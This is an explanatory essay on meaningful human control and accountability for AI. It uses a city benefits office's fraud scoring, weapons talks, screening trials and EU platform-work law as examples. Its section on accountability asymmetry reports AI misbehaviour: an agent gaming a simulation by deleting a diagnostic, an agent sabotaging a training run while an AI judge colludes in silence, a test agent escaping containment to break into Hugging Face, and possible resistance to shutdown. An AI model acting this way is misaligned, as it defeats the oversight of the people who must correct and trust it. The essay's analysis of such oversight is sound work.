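People can exercise control in advance by defining a domain outside which the system must not act. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. Under boxed autonomy, a person confines the system to an operational box. Under denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event. Under supervised autonomy, people watch the system at all times and step in when necessary.

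Amoroso and Tamburrini later expressed the choice between such policies as if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the system will perform its task, and the "then" part states what a human must do. The benefits office could adopt a rule that if a decision would reduce a household's income, an official must make it. Another rule might be that if a claimant has reported domestic violence, the software may not score the claim.

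Such rules are easier to check than an instruction to use good judgment. An auditor could search the logs for scored claims from people who had reported violence, and each one found would be a breach. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the office might not have thought of this one until a woman who had reported violence lost her payments.

### Risk tiers in Europe and Canada

Risk tiers group decisions by their stakes and attach requirements to each group. The EU's AI Act does this only partly. It puts a list of uses in one high-risk category, and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate" with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider must build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't set how many people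 must review a case or for how long.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, sorts decisions into four impact levels. A Level I decision has little or no impact, and its effects are brief and easy to reverse. A Level IV decision has very high impact, and its effects are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at specified points, and a human must make the final decision.

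Canada's levels are more predictable, because a department that knows its level also knows whether a person must decide. But they set few requirements for the quality of that person's review. The European standard could in principle require a 30-minute check for a stopped payment and a monthly sample check for address changes, but someone would first have to show that anything less was not commensurate.

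The benefits office needs tiers for its individual decisions, since the same software may be harmless in one and dangerous in another. It might sort them like this:

| Decision | What a mistake could cause | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misspelt address | A late letter | The software acts, and an official looks at a few cases a month |
| Paying an unflagged claim | Lost public money, some of it recoverable | The software acts, and an official fully checks a random sample |
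| Asking for a missing document | A stopped payment, if the claimant never sees the letter | The software writes, and an official contacts anyone who does not reply |
| Stopping a payment | Unpaid rent, perhaps eviction | An official investigates for 30 minutes before anything happens |
| Referring someone for prosecution | A criminal record | Officials decide, and may not use the score |

Setting the fraud threshold deserves at least as much care as stopping a payment because the threshold affects all 10,000 claims, even though the decision doesn't name any claimant.

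The office could do much of this with its existing 150 hours. If it raised the threshold until the software flagged 260 claims, checking them properly would take 130 hours. The official could use the other 20 to check 40 unflagged claims chosen at random. This sample is small, so if 2% of unflagged claims contained a serious mistake, there would be a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that a month's sample included none of them. Over six months, that chance would fall below 1%.

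### The Delft framework

Tiers focus on the decision and the person closest to it. Calvert, of Delft University of Technology, instead maps everyone who can influence a system, including people far from its daily operation. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. These include tracking, tracing, involving a broad range of stakeholders, making the roles of person and machine explicit, and providing a backup in case control fails, which earlier theories of meaningful human control had left out.

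The framework has three layers. The inner layer, closest to the operation, contains the technology, its user and sometimes a remote supervisor. The middle layer contains the designers, the people who train the user, and the environment in which the system works. The outer layer contains government, regulators and society. In the benefits office, the official is in the inner layer, the software company's engineers are in the middle layer, and the council is in the outer layer.

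To apply the framework, a team works through five tasks:

- It identifies the parts of the whole system and marks each as close to the operation or distant from it.
- It examines how far each person or machine close to the operation can control it, and how they can improve with experience.
- It does the same for the distant parties, who can change the system through new software, training or rules.
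- It traces the chain of control from each person to the technology, checks that they have the knowledge and ability to act, and decides where a backup is necessary.
- It works out how human reasons enter the design, and how people will check that the system still follows them.

The exercise could change where the benefits office looks for a remedy. If 600 of 1,000 flags are wrong, more training for the official would improve control near the operation, but a fix by the engineers could keep the wrong flags from reaching the official. The framework also requires a way for the engineers to learn of the problem.

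Calvert suggests three steps for adapting the framework to a field: match it to the field's laws and constraints, define where people must intervene, and test the result with those who will use or regulate it. In his hypothetical medical example, physicians approve each AI diagnosis before treatment, and the system alerts them when its confidence is low.

The framework doesn't calculate how much control is enough, so a city could complete all five tasks and still allow only nine minutes per claim. Calvert offers the framework as guidance rather than a process to follow blindly. Research on measuring meaningful human control is ongoing and tends to be specific to each field.

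### Five patterns for military teams

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, begin with what the person must be able to know. They describe five patterns of control, each of which makes different mental demands.

| Pattern | How people control the machine | What this depends on | Example |
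|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One operator directs or supervises it as it acts | Awareness of the current situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | Several operators share the task | Awareness pooled across the team | The Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft |
| Prior | Someone gives precise instructions in advance | Anticipating what the machine will meet | The Harpy, a munition that searches for a specified radar signature |
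| Goal-based | Someone gives a goal, and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipation, plus understanding how the machine will pursue the goal | The fictional drones in the film *Slaughterbots* |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust, built up over time | Soldiers and robots searching a house |

Human control can still be meaningful when people exercise it in advance. The Harpy may attack a radar two hours after its last human instruction, but it can't operate for longer than that, it looks for only one kind of target, and its makers did not design it for unpredictable places such as cities. The drones in *Slaughterbots* hunt people whose photographs someone has uploaded. To control them in advance, an operator would have to know how they would respond to bystanders, lookalikes and half-hidden faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues think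 an operator is unlikely to know this, so they judge the drones insufficiently controllable and unethical.

In another example of how prior control can fail, an operator plans a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred buildings, and the drone then meets a funeral procession. The drone follows its instructions perfectly, but the operator never decided what it should do near a funeral.

A fast tempo, a need for radio silence, poor communication links and large numbers of machines favour patterns further down the table, while unpredictable surroundings and high risk favour those nearer the top. The choice is difficult because a battle can have all of these features at once. Van Diggelen and colleagues hope that teaming will eventually combine the advantages of the other patterns, but they did not consider it feasible when they wrote. AI agents have become much better at coordinating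 since then, though soldiers would still need evidence from conditions like those of the mission before trusting one.

### Mammograms: one reader or two

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that fitting oversight to risk can work. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

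Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news site ecancer.

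Most women in the AI group had fewer people read their scans, and the group as a whole did at least as well. Requiring two people to read every scan would have looked like stricter oversight, but it would have taken more of the radiologists' time and found fewer cancers.

However, the software in the trial both chose how many radiologists would read each scan and helped them read it, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the tiers. And because the software's score set the level of review, a cancer that it badly underrated would get only one reader, who could see the low score. Still, every scan had at least one reader, whereas nobody at the benefits office reads an unflagged claim.

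### Acne prescriptions: review that loosens in stages

Oversight can also change as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, a pilot approved by Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages of oversight in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

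The pilot also lets the system choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Mistakes with these are usually less serious than mistakes with heart drugs, for example. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewal covers far more drugs but involves less uncertainty, because a clinician has already chosen the medicine for that patient.

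Moving from approval to later review is a large change because physicians can then only correct mistakes, not prevent them. The first 100 cases are fairly weak evidence for taking that step. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). After 500 patients, that chance would be below 1%, but it would still be 61% for a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000. These figures assume that physicians recognise every mistake they see, which becomes less likely if they start to skim after the first 90 prescriptions look fine.

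Patient numbers alone are therefore a poor reason to loosen review. A better rule would also require a low rate of mistakes at each stage, and would restore the physician's prior approval if the weekly samples showed more mistakes or the company changed the model. The benefits office could apply the same rule to its stopped payments, but because 60% of its flags are wrong, it would stay in the first stage for some time.

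### Weapons

With weapons, mistakes are irreversible, decisions may be too fast for review, and an enemy tries to cause as much confusion as possible. A US Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British defence policy similarly refers to the "appropriate form of human involvement" for each use, but neither phrase specifies a minimum level of human involvement.

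Governments have discussed shared rules for autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A 2025 background paper for the talks, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, concerns "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

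The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description roughly settles which weapons the rules would cover, but not how much human control they would require.

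It is uncertain even which systems are covered. Earlier drafts required a system's components to be functionally integrated. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the looser phrase "operating together" could cover a changing network of sensors and software, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That makes it hard to say whose judgment should govern the system.

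Campaigners were disappointed with the report. The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the report understated the progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

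The treaty's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. By one campaign's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). According to Løvold's pro-treaty account of the last night, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the proposal at about two in the morning was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

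The experts have until the end of 2028 to draw up an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Armies already use autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". People controlled the swarm almost entirely by choosing where and when to use it, so their control was only as good as their knowledge of who was in the area.

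The ICRC would replace some of this discretion with fixed limits. It proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to targets that are military objects by nature (ICRC, 2026). A radar station like those the Harpy attacks would probably qualify, while a house where soldiers are sleeping would not. Fixed limits may sometimes forbid an attack that a careful commander could have justified, but they remove the need to trust the commander's own view of how much care was appropriate.

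### Who decides what is appropriate?

"Appropriate" and "commensurate" are weak standards if the organisation that wants to use a system also decides what they mean. The benefits office has a savings target and too few staff, so it has a strong incentive to decide that light oversight is appropriate. If its rules required a full investigation before stopping a payment, it could "pause" payments instead and put pauses in a lower tier, even though the claimant's rent would still go unpaid.

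Measurable criteria would make this harder. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that meaningful human control can serve its moral purpose only if people define it by specific, measurable criteria. The office's rule could cover any action that leaves a household without its full payment for more than two days, whatever the office calls it. An auditor could check that from bank records.

A benefits office should also have evidence before it reduces oversight. The Swedish researchers could justify using a single reader for most scans because they had compared the results with those of two readers. The office could keep its 30-minute check until a trial on old claims justified a shorter one.

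Finally, a body outside the office using the system could choose the tier. EU legislators put benefits decisions on the high-risk list, and Utah's pilot needed the state's approval. Canadian departments, however, assess their own systems with a standard questionnaire, although they must publish the results. An outside body may know too little about the work to set every detail, so it could set the tier and a minimum level of review and let the office do more. The office would still have some discretion, but it could no longer use it to lower the standard quietly.

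The same remedies are harder to apply to weapons. Armed forces can set measurable criteria when they buy a system. A note for a side event at the UN talks, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes procurement as the stage where they specify how people and machines will interact. A contract could limit how long a munition may search and what it may attack. But much of the evidence about its performance would be secret, and no outside body has the authority to put a state's weapons in a stricter tier. The ministry that wrote the limits could also waive them if a war was going badly.

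## Who has to answer to whom when an AI system does harm?

Suppose the benefits office has stopped payments to the woman who moved three times to escape a violent partner, and she has lost her flat. She asks why and gets three answers that are true but don't help her. The official says the software flagged her claim, the software company says the city chose the threshold, and the head of the office says the official had the final say.

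Better review might have prevented the mistake. Now that the harm has happened, she needs somebody obliged to explain it to her and put it right.

### An actor, a forum and a consequence

Research on accountability for AI often starts from a definition that Bovens proposed for public bodies in the EU in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist.

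This definition excludes much of what people call accountability. If the city publishes its error rates online, that is transparency, since nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting claimants before buying the software is participation, which comes before a decision, while accountability comes after it.

The consequences need not be punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot fine anyone but can embarrass an agency into paying compensation, or persuade parliament to put pressure on a minister. For Bovens, consequences only have to be possible. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same elements in the Magna Carta of 1215. The barons were to elect 25 from among themselves. Any four of the 25 could bring a complaint to the king and claim immediate redress, and if he refused, the 25 could use force. Today, a claimant may only be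 able to submit a form that goes back to the office she is complaining about.

Kun adds a step in which someone changes the AI system in response to the judgment. Without it, the office could compensate one woman for being flagged over her house moves and then flag another for the same reason the next month.

The benefits office may have to answer to several forums at once: the council, a tribunal, an auditor, professional bodies and claimants' associations. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own criteria, so the council might praise savings that the tribunal later finds unlawful. Bovens also doubts that public panels and interest groups always count as forums, since many of them can't impose consequences.

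### Many hands

The opposite difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that a forum can't tell who should answer for it. The people who shaped a policy may also leave before its results appear. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". At the benefits office, the manager who set the threshold may have moved to another department two years ago.

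Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond.

| Strategy | Who answers | In the benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation | A tribunal orders the city to repay the claimant | The people who caused the harm may never hear of it |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top | The head of the office answers to the council | The blame may be out of proportion to what that person did |
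| Collective | Any member, for the whole | The city disciplines the entire fraud team | It treats a clerk like the manager who set the threshold |
| Individual | Each person, for their own part | The official, the manager and the treasurer answer separately | Someone has to find out who did what |

Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest basis for penalties. In a fraud scandal at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it mattered whether someone had ordered the secret accounts, condoned them or merely processed data. But a claimant who has lost her flat can't be expected to find out who did what. The city could answer to her as an organisation and then establish each person's part internally.

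### Supply chains that nobody controls

An internal investigation works only if the people responsible are inside the organisation. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) shows that they often are not. Companies now build AI products from services that other companies own and run, with data passing between them. One firm, for example, sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. If the underlying service recognises some groups badly, every product that relies on it has the same fault, but a student wrongly accused of cheating sees only the university's role.

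Suppose the benefits office's provider rents a language model from one company, runs it in another company's data centre and buys address histories from a data broker. The broker changes how it records temporary addresses, which raises the scores of people in refuges. The broker knows nothing about benefits, the provider doesn't know the format changed, and the official sees only a higher score.

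An ordinary organisation has someone at the top who can order the others to explain themselves. Cobbe and colleagues note that a supply chain typically has no one in overall control, and its members may know little about companies one or two steps away. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a member can see along the chain. The chain can also change from one case to the next. For example, a separate company joins the chain when software detects a face in a video and sends that company the image for identification.

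Testing each part separately is not enough. If four services each handle 98% of claims correctly and their errors are independent, only about 92% of claims (0.98⁴) pass through all four without an error. Of the office's 10,000 monthly claims, nearly 800 would be mishandled at least once, although every supplier could truthfully report 98% accuracy.

The suppliers may honestly not know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that companies may keep a known risk confidential, may not realise that they have created one, or may each supply something harmless that becomes risky only in combination with the rest. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that research on the relationships between organisations in these chains is still relatively undeveloped, so outsiders have little documentation to go on. A city that wants answers should therefore start by requiring a list of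 its provider's suppliers.

Courts have made some progress in assigning responsibility. Under EU data protection law, the main duties fall on the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that one chain of data processing can have several controllers, including organisations that never had access to the data. But a controller is not usually responsible for the parts of the chain before or after those it influences, so when a fault arises between two companies, it may still be that neither is responsible.

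### Banks's relational theory of oversight

Legal categories divide responsibility after harm has occurred. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) focuses more on whether the people around a system talk to one another early enough to prevent it. Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, and that regulators concentrate too much on the relationship between one reviewer and one machine.

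The theory draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in radiology, policing, financial trading and law develops through interactions with others. If so, the city can't just train an official in oversight and then have them work alone. Banks discusses three relationships in particular.

**Among the professionals who use AI.** When an official is unsure about a file, a precise-looking score or a fluent summary makes asking a colleague seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users trusted and preferred the models that did so. Banks expects officials who get used to such agreement to become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues. The benefits office could schedule a weekly hour for officials to argue about difficult claims, including some on which they and the software had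 agreed.

**Between professionals and developers.** Developers need to watch the work being done as well as ask experts about it, and professionals can help select data, monitor the system and interpret its outputs. An engineer who spent a day at the office would discover the nine-minute reviews. The official might learn that the software counts house moves, and tell the engineer why that is a bad idea. But someone who has helped build a system may be slow to report its faults, so the city would still need an auditor with no part in the project.

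**Between professionals and the people their decisions affect.** The claimant knows why she moved, but the official and the engineer can't learn the reason from the score. If the office stops her payment before speaking to her, it acts without the most important fact in the case.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* similarly concludes that judges who review each output of a high-risk system can't carry out all the oversight the AI Act requires, because the task is too big for them alone. Banks's theory is so far an argument based on research in other fields. A useful study would compare the number of wrongly stopped payments in offices that hold such discussions with the number in offices that don't.

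### Explanations owed to a particular person

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives a reason to treat the claimant as more than a source of information. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked whether a responsible person had control over an action and knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh also considers the person affected by the action, whom he calls the "patient" of responsibility, and who may demand reasons for what was done.

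What counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. An engineer may want to know how much each input contributed to the score. The claimant wants to know which facts led the office to suspect her, whether those facts were correct and what she can do about it. An accurate statement such as "Your risk score was 0.83" gives her nothing to dispute, but if the office tells her "We suspected fraud because you gave three addresses in a year", she can reply that she was in a refuge.

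Appointing a responsible AI officer would be better for a city than having nobody in charge, but it would not satisfy all of these requirements. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning the good conduct of an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call them to account. A conscientious officer may have the virtue while the mechanism is missing, because the appointment does not determine who may question the officer, how soon the officer must reply, or what happens if the reply is poor. It also does not bring the official, the engineer and the claimant into the same conversation. If the officer has no power over the threshold or the provider, the job may be little more than another moral crumple zone.

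### Accountability asymmetry

Accountability also affects people before anything goes wrong. An official tempted to sign a file unread knows that the decision may come up at an appeal or when they apply for promotion. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that nothing comparable restrains an AI system with authority to act. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but it has no career or freedom to lose. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

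A simple model of deterrence shows the difference. Say that a shortcut is worth *b* to an official, that someone will discover it with probability *p*, and that discovery will cost the official *s*. The official has a selfish reason to refrain if

*ps* > *b*

For an AI system with no personal stake, *s* is zero, so raising *p* through better audits does not deter it. Audits can still help people correct the system, and good training may make it less likely to take the shortcut. Developers could perhaps give a system something to lose, but DeBardeleben warns that it might then hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

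DeBardeleben's main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by removing a diagnostic that shows the physics is wrong. At the benefits office, an agent told to clear incomplete claims might close them after three days without a reply. Both shortcuts achieve the assigned goal. A person who took either one could expect to have to explain it to a superior.

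Since the agent can't be deterred in this way, people have to limit what it can do. DeBardeleben would set the agent's authority according to how much it can change and how hard the changes are to undo, and would not let the process that proposes an action be the only one that reviews it. A second AI model may not be an independent reviewer. In one simulation by Anthropic, an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge did not report the sabotage because it had the same objection.

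The office might let its agent send up to 40 letters a day but allow only an official to close a claim or change a deadline. If a faulty update made every letter wrong and staff checked them daily, at most 40 households would be affected before anyone noticed. Without the limit, the agent could send wrong letters to thousands of households overnight.

One objection is that the law already holds companies liable for defective autopilots and medical devices without needing to deter the devices themselves. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but replies that liability determines who pays after a failure, and prevents the failure only if the organisation acts on it beforehand by setting permissions, requiring approvals and keeping logs.

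This approach also keeps attention on human decisions. In July 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI security test escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben rejects the description that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed. Nobody directed each action, but people made those three choices and can be asked to justify them.

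### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 already gives people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo a right to answers about the software that may assign their jobs, set their pay and close their accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million. Their new rights include rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

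Under Article 10 of the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and must give those staff the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act does not explicitly protect the overseer's job.

Article 11 sets out a platform's duties to individual workers. A driver can demand an explanation of a decision and discuss it with a contact person with the authority to do the job. If the platform closes the driver's account, it must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If a decision has infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

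Workers can hold platforms to account collectively, through their representatives. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, involve the representatives in the evaluation, and send them the results. The representatives may also bring in an expert to help them assess changes to the systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for that expert, within reason. A union with the evaluation and a statistician may be able to tell whether the software treats night workers unfairly, which one driver can't do alone.

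Most of these rights do not yet exist in practice. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). The four are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre...*). Just before the deadline, about half of the remaining countries were debating legislation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law, so in the other countries a driver whose account is closed has to rely on older laws.

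Subcontracting can complicate even a well-designed right. Some food delivery riders in Germany work for subcontractors. If a subcontractor employs the rider and the platform's software assigns the work, each company can send the rider to the other for an explanation. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has asked the government for a draft bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support such a ban on subcontracted labour. With no subcontractor involved, the platform would have to answer to the rider.

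### What the benefits office would owe

The directive does not protect benefit claimants, but the city could adopt similar duties. The deadlines below are only illustrative.

| Who explains | To whom | What, and by when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official who proposes to stop a payment | The claimant, with an adviser if she wants one | Written reasons two weeks before the payment stops, and a conversation within three working days if she asks | The payment continues until she has had an answer |
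| The head of the office | An independent tribunal | The full file, including the time spent on the review, within two weeks of an appeal | The tribunal can restore the payment and order compensation |
| The provider | The city and the data protection authority | What raised the score, within five working days of a question | The city can withhold fees or suspend the software |
| The manager who set the threshold and workload | The council, in a meeting open to claimants' groups | Wrongly stopped payments and review times, every three months | The council can change the threshold or pay for more staff |

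The first letter would tell the woman that the office was concerned about her three addresses. She could explain, and the official could end the inquiry before she missed any rent. The office would then have to look for others in her position, because if 50 households lost money after moving house and only five complained, correcting those five cases would leave 45 households without a remedy.

Continuing payments during a dispute costs money. Suppose claimants dispute 100 proposed benefit stops a month, 30 of them rightly, and two weeks of benefits cost €500. The city would pay €35,000 a month to people who were not entitled to it, though it might recover some. Stopping payments first would take only €15,000 a month from claimants who were entitled to it, but a household that can't pay its rent may lose far more than €500. A city that stopped payments first would at least need a fund that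 could pay urgent rent the same day.

The provider's duties have to be in the contract, because the city has the most influence before it signs. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, treats procurement as the point where a government delegates its authority to a system's design. Santoro also distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how to weigh fairness against efficiency. The provider can answer for a badly calibrated score, but only the manager and the council can answer for choosing a threshold that puts hundreds of honest people under suspicion.

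Santoro worries that when systems keep adjusting themselves, no official may be able to explain fully how the software resolved such trade-offs. The city could treat that as a failure in itself and bar the office from using the score against the claimant if nobody can give her reasons by the deadline.

### Can anyone audit a relationship?

An auditor can quickly check whether a city has appointed a responsible officer, but checking whether an official listened to a claimant is much harder. A city that relies on relationships between officials and claimants could therefore say they are good, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

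However, relationships do leave evidence. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal by Cobbe and others for "reviewability", the recording of suitable information throughout the process, from the choice of problem onwards. The benefits office could record when a claimant asked a question, what it replied, whether the decision changed and whether anyone told the provider. Crick similarly wants evidence for any claim that oversight is meaningful, and makes contestability one of three tests of human involvement, along with controllability and authority.

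Records can distort the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (2025) is about how record-keeping reshapes oversight. If an auditor measures how quickly officials reply, they may send a standard paragraph within the hour. The auditor should also telephone 20 claimants and ask each why the office stopped their payment. If only eight can answer, the office is sending letters on time but not explaining its decisions to most claimants.

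### When one side has the power

A more serious objection is that dialogue between unequal parties can be hollow. A claimant who depends on the office for next month's rent may prefer not to argue with it. The city may be just as weak in dealing with its provider. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a large AI company depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on it for essential functions. Kun notes that a forum often can't get detailed information without the actor's co-operation, and that a powerful actor may refuse to give an account.

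The weaker side needs protections that do not depend on the stronger side's goodwill, such as continued payments during a dispute and a rule that the office must prove its case. It also needs advisers and expert help, and several cities could negotiate with a provider together. An auditor could check whether these measures work by comparing similar appeals. If claimants with an adviser win 60% of the time and those without one win 20%, the outcome depends too much on whether the claimant had an adviser.

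The objection is still partly right. Delivery workers may have a union, but many claimants have no organisation to represent them. And the discussions that Banks recommends can improve a system without giving the people it harms any power over it, so these discussions need to be combined with a forum that can impose consequences.

### Does sharing responsibility let people off?

Making one person liable would be simpler than dividing responsibility among the official, the manager, the provider and the broker. If all four share it, each may feel less responsible, and a claimant who sues may find them blaming one another.

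This objection treats several kinds of responsibility as one. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* draws on a classification that separates culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Many people can owe an explanation without all being culpable, and an organisation can owe compensation even if none of its staff behaved badly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also proposes making suppliers answerable without reducing the duties of the organisation that uses the system. It would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

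The claimant should not have to wait until liability is divided among those responsible. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and for enterprise liability, which falls on the business as a whole. Another established solution is joint liability, which lets an injured person recover the full sum from any one of those responsible, who can then claim shares from the others.

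Suppose the woman loses €3,000, a court holds the provider 60% responsible and the city 40%, and the provider has gone bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, she receives €1,200. Under joint liability, the city pays her the full €3,000 and absorbs the provider's €1,800 share. That is harsh on the city if the provider was mostly at fault. But the city, unlike the woman, chose the provider and could have checked its finances or required insurance before signing the contract.

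## What can public deliberation decide about AI, and whom does it bind?

A court can order the city to compensate the woman who lost her flat, but it will not decide how many honest people the city may put under suspicion to catch one cheat. Someone else has to choose that number, and knowing how the software works is not enough to choose it.

Suppose the provider's engineers offer the city two thresholds. The current one flags 1,000 claims a month, of which 400 are fraudulent and 600 are honest. A higher one would flag 260, of which 170 are fraudulent and 90 are honest. Keeping the current threshold catches 230 more frauds and puts 510 more honest people under suspicion, or about 2.2 for each extra fraud caught. The engineers are the right people to estimate these figures, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide whether 2.2 is too many.

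Public deliberation is one way to answer such questions. Participants give their judgment after hearing one another's reasons, whereas an ordinary poll records what people already think. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the stakes justify the cost of the process. The fraud threshold meets all three conditions.

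Deliberation is poorly suited to other decisions. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens can say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and can later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical fault takes specialist knowledge and speed, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials must act quickly, but citizens can set limits on their powers beforehand. For frontier AI, citizens might help decide what level of danger justifies halting a training run, and leave a supervisor to judge whether a particular run has reached it.

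### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. One on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, organised by EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage.

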